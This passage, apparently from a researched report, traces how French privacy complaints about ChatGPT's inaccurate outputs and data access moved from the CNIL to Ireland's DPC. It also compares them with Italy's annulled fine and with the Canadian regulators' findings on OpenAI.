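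Libeau and Bothorel could expect OpenAI to publish a notice that non-users of ChatGPT can read, listing at least the types of source it had used, but not to contact them personally. Libeau could use robots.txt to keep the contents of his own website out of future training data. Bothorel has much less control, because most online information about a member of parliament is on sites that belong to newspapers and public bodies.

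The CNIL has since addressed a point about access that Denis left open in 2023. It recommends that the developer of a generative model query the model, using carefully chosen prompts and details the applicant supplies, to see what it has memorised about that person. Libeau could send his name and the title of his font and ask for the results. They would be only a sample of what the model had memorised about him, but he had no recognised way to request them in 2023.

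The guidance helps least with accuracy. It covers the development of AI systems and deals mainly with data that a model has memorised from its training text. If ChatGPT learned a wrong date of birth for Bothorel from a web page, he could ask OpenAI to correct the training data or, if retraining was too costly, to filter the answer. The biography ChatGPT invented for Libeau may not come from an error in the training data, so there may be nothing there to correct. The recommendations are also not binding, and the Irish authority, which is now the lead regulator for OpenAI, does not have to follow them.

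### Clarification or delay

Denis has defended this order of work in general terms. In the foreword to the 2023 report she wrote that support and sanctions are both necessary but that "one must precede the other". In January 2024 she summed up the CNIL's method for advertising cookies and mobile apps as "consult, clarify, check", and said she wanted to extend it to other technologies. The argument for this approach is fairness, since a company can reasonably object to a fine under rules that the regulator has yet to work out. The CNIL also lacked technical means. It said in May 2023 that it needed to develop a tool for auditing AI systems, and in spring 2025 Denis still listed methods and tools for checking them among the aims of its 2025–2028 plan.

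Support for innovation may also have displaced enforcement, though this is an inference from the CNIL's record, not a claim by a named critic. While the OpenAI control was open, the CNIL advised the AI platform Hugging Face and chose the government's own language model, Albert, for a support programme. In its first guidance sheets, the CNIL mostly told developers what they were allowed to do. Barrot, the digital minister, had wanted to regulate ChatGPT rather than block it. The CNIL's approach matched that preference, although nothing shows that he influenced it. Denis herself wrote that support works partly because sanctions deter, but the CNIL had not publicly sanctioned OpenAI over generative AI.

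Neither explanation fits all three claims. For about ten months, from April 2023 to February 2024, the CNIL could have decided the case alone. Waiting for clearer rules was defensible for the claims about accuracy and access to a model, which raised unsettled questions. But Vilain's complaint was about whether a sign-up page shows a privacy policy before it collects someone's details. That is a routine question under the GDPR, and an agent could have checked it online in an afternoon.

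## The transfer of responsibility to Ireland and what is known of the outcome

On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) notified OpenAI that it recognised OpenAI Ireland Limited as the company's establishment in the EU. The Irish company became the controller for ChatGPT users in Europe the same day. From then on, the CNIL could no longer be sure of deciding the OpenAI case alone. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later annulled Italy's fine, that it had founded the Irish company on 24 March 2023.

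### How the one-stop-shop divides the work

Once OpenAI was established in Ireland, the DPC became the lead authority for its cross-border cases under the one-stop-shop. ITPro noted that Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had all chosen Ireland before OpenAI.

The other authorities still have a role in such cases. A French resident can still complain to the CNIL, which forwards the complaint to Dublin and passes on the replies. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the CNIL and any other authority concerned. They can object to the draft, and the EDPB settles any dispute that remains. If the DPC finds a breach, it issues the decision against OpenAI. If it proposes to reject the complaint, the CNIL has to adopt the rejection, which the complainant can then challenge in a French court.

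A national authority can still act alone if a case substantially affects people only in its own country, if it needs to take urgent provisional measures, or if the lead authority declines the case. Bothorel could have argued that a wrong date of birth for a French politician matters only in France, but Austria's authority did not accept sole jurisdiction over a very similar complaint.

### The Italian fine and breaches that had already ended

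The GDPR has no express rule for a case that is already open when a company acquires an EU establishment. The EDPB addressed this on 9 July 2019 in an opinion that the French and Swedish authorities had requested. Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority, and competence can change until there is a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the CNIL would have found it awkward to ignore after requesting it.

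The opinion could be read in more than one way on breaches that ended before OpenAI had an EU establishment. Any failure by the company to report a data leak in March 2023 was over by 2024, but the breach concerning Bothorel was continuing if ChatGPT still gave a wrong date of birth for him. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) quotes a footnote in the ChatGPT task force's report, under which pending cases about continuing breaches "should be transferred" to the lead authority. The Garante concluded that it could keep cases about breaches that had ended.

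The Garante had formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the DPC's notice. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for five breaches. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It considered OpenAI's cooperation when setting the fine. It sent the file to the DPC under the one-stop-shop, as Garante Privacy (2024) announced. Accuracy was one of the grounds for the emergency order of March 2023 but is not among the five breaches, so it was probably the matter that the Garante considered still open and left to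 Ireland.

On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the power to make it. In her view the Garante had begun the case lawfully but should have handed it over as soon as the DPC recognised the Irish company. The Garante relied on a passage in the 2019 opinion stating that the questions it addressed concerned "mainly" continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only" and read the passage as a remark about frequency, since a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one.

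Her other main reason was practical. If competence depended on whether each breach had ended, an authority or court would have to examine the breach before it knew who had the power to examine it. One case could also be split between two authorities, as this one had been. The Garante objected that the rules in force at the time of a breach should govern it. The judge replied that the rules had stayed the same and only a fact had changed, since OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU.

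She did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the judgment does not settle whether the company committed the breaches. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not seen the reasons and could not say whether it would appeal. No appeal is publicly known. The full reasons became available on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

A week later, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the judge had explained why the Garante lost its power but not how the DPC could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. If the court is right about Italy and the DPC has no power over that period, nobody can punish what OpenAI did then. They also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen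 European authorities are investigating separately. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all those cases by opening a recognised EU office before any of them ended.

The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing supports the critics. It covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, which is hard to apply to work that OpenAI did before it had one. But the opinion provides for the transfer of "any" pending case, so the judge could rely on it. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. Until it does, there are three competing answers to who can act when no authority has reached a final decision.

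| View | Breach over before 15 February 2024, such as a sign-up page since corrected | Breach continuing after that date, such as a false date of birth that ChatGPT still gives |
|---|---|---|
| Garante | National authority | DPC |
| Tribunale di Roma | DPC | DPC |
| Christakis and Monga | National authority, as the DPC probably has no power | DPC |

An Italian judgment does not bind the CNIL. By the Garante's reasoning, the CNIL could have kept Vilain's complaint if OpenAI had corrected its sign-up page by then, but the complaints about accuracy would have gone to the Irish regulator as long as the errors persisted.

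### The argument that OpenAI still decides in the United States

The CNIL might have had another way to keep the whole case. In January 2019 it penalised Google even though the company's European headquarters were in Dublin. The CNIL found that the Irish office "did not have decision-making powers" over the processing in question, so Google had no lead authority for it and the CNIL could act alone. Olejnik (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI. By August 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy mentioned an Irish unit, but Olejnik argued that the American company still decided how ChatGPT used personal data.

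In Austria, noyb made the same argument. It filed its complaint of 29 April 2024 against the American company, OpenAI OpCo, and asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop-shop, arguing that OpenAI still made the real decisions in the United States. The argument is strong for the period that the French complaints cover. OpenAI had already released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it founded the Irish company, which therefore cannot have decided how to train them. The argument is harder to judge for later models, because outsiders cannot see how much say OpenAI's Dublin staff have.

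The authorities did not accept it. On 23 May 2024 the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and warned that, if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland because OpenAI had its main establishment there. In June it asked noyb to clarify its request, and on 6 September it concluded that the case was not Austria's alone. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records these steps but does not give the authority's reasons. In Rome both sides accepted that Ireland had been the lead authority since 15 February 2024, so the question did not arise.

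### What is known of the French complaints

No CNIL decision, closing letter or transfer to Ireland is publicly known for any of the five complaints. Any record is most likely to be on Légifrance (where the French state publishes official decisions), in the EDPB's register of one-stop-shop cases, in an answer to a member of parliament, or in letters the complainants have kept. The complainants may know more than the public, and under Article 78 they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

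Some evidence makes a transfer plausible. Judge Colla noted that other authorities had opened cases about the same conduct before declining competence and sending all their files to the DPC. She cited three documents that OpenAI had submitted but did not name the authorities, which could include the CNIL.

Other evidence suggests that some authorities took longer to give up their cases. William Fry reported after the task force's May 2024 report that several authorities still had investigations open from before the change. The Cross-Border Data Forum article describes a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from the authority of another, unnamed EU country said that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would come out imminently. By March 2026 no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and the article suggests that the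 move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations.

### Complaints that reached Dublin

A Dutch case shows what could have happened to a French complaint after a transfer. On 17 June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them used to train any of its models. They also asked for its legal basis and for the names of the third parties that had supplied or received their data. Dissatisfied with the reply, they complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The authority sent the complaint to the DPC on 2 April 2024, although both the request and the complaint dated from before the change. This transfer does not settle the dispute about finished breaches, because a failure to answer an access request properly continues until the company corrects it.

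The Data Protection Commission wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024, almost six months after receiving the case. Irish law lets the Commission seek an amicable resolution when the two sides seem likely to agree, and the Commission considers complaints about access well suited to this. OpenAI replied to the complainant on 16 October with a copy of the personal data it held, the categories of data, who had received them, and how long it kept data. It also said that it used publicly available information from the internet as training data. The complainant replied the next day that OpenAI's system still did not make their data easy to access, and raised their right to object to the use of that data for training.

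In its answer of 4 November, OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found no match. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on the content of their account.

The DPC then gave the complainant a deadline to say if they were still unhappy. It heard nothing more and treated the complaint as resolved, which under Irish law meant the complainant had withdrawn it. It informed the Dutch authority on 1 April 2025 and signed the record on 9 May, nearly two years after the original request.

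The complainant gained some things from this process, including a promise about future training that OpenAI did not have to make in 2023. But the DPC never decided whether OpenAI's first answer had breached Article 15, or whether holding data that nobody can search by person is compatible with the right of access. The complainant's last recorded message was an objection, and their silence after that was enough to end the case. A dissatisfied complainant can ask the Irish High Court to review the DPC's process, but that is a lot to expect of a private individual in another country. A similar procedure might have brought Libeau a promise to filter his name, but no ruling on the invented biography.

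Complainants backed by an organisation can pursue a case for longer. In June 2024 OpenAI sent noyb's Austrian client a new reply to the access request, but noyb considered it incomplete. In July the Austrian authority gave notice of a settlement and allowed two weeks to challenge it. noyb filed objections, and the case went to Ireland, where the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending around December 2025.

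noyb's Norwegian complaint concerns a far more damaging error than a wrong birthday, since ChatGPT had falsely told a user that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. On 20 March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model to stop producing such results. By 30 June the DPC had taken the lead, and in about January 2026 noyb listed this case too as pending. A DPC decision on either complaint would probably answer Libeau and Bothorel better than anything the CNIL has published, because both complaints concern the accuracy of what ChatGPT generates about a person.

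The DPC has been willing to confront other AI developers. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and ways to object. In August 2024 it took the social network X to the Irish High Court over the use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. Both cases concerned current or planned training, whereas the French complaints were about a product already on the market and models that OpenAI had already trained.

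### What the Canadian regulators found

Canada's regulators finished their case without having to hand it over midway. The federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, one day before the CNIL confirmed its first two complaints. The investigation began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. In May 2023 the commissioner closed that complaint but continued the investigation by opening a wider joint inquiry with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta.

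The investigators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, online and in Canada. They also tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, according to Commission d’accès à l’information du Québec's *Enquête conjointe sur OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They created accounts, recorded how often ChatGPT warned users about errors, and tried the data export tool. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the French complainants used it. They published their report on 6 May 2026.

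OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented to its use of what they had put online. The Canadian federal, British Columbian and Albertan authorities rejected this because the material included sensitive information and people could not reasonably have expected anyone to train a language model on it. They also held that OpenAI needed users' express consent to train on their chats. Quebec's authority criticised the notice given to users of the free web version and found that OpenAI should have excluded chats from training by default. Of the Canadian findings, these apply least well to France, because Canadian law relies much more on consent than the GDPR does.

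The same three authorities found that OpenAI had failed to meet its duty of accuracy. The company had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had never assessed how accurate they were about people. Its warnings were not prominent enough, and users often had no sources with which to check an answer. Quebec made no finding on accuracy because its law differs. The three authorities judged OpenAI on its testing and warnings, so they did not have to decide how many errors about people a chatbot may make.

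All four authorities found OpenAI's arrangements for access and correction inadequate, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The exported account data were hard to read and did not always include everything the company held. For training data, OpenAI gave access only to information that it could tie to the applicant alone, so someone with a common name might learn only that the name appeared in the data. OpenAI blocked disputed details from ChatGPT's answers only if it could verify that they were about the applicant. The authorities acknowledged the technical difficulty but held that a company that had collected so much personal information with so few limits had to do more.

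The four authorities disagreed about whether OpenAI had since fixed the problems. The federal commissioner considered the matter conditionally resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved because models built on scraped data still breached their consent rules. Quebec treated consent as unresolved and most of the remaining issues as conditionally resolved.

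By then, OpenAI had retired the older models and begun masking names and phone numbers in its training data. It had also started using web search for correction requests, so that ChatGPT could answer from current public information about a person. This would help Bothorel more than a filter that hides his date of birth, since the date is easy to find. It would help Libeau less if there is little about him on the web. OpenAI also promised to make its data exports easier to understand and to explain better how people can challenge what they contain. Both changes were due by early November 2026.
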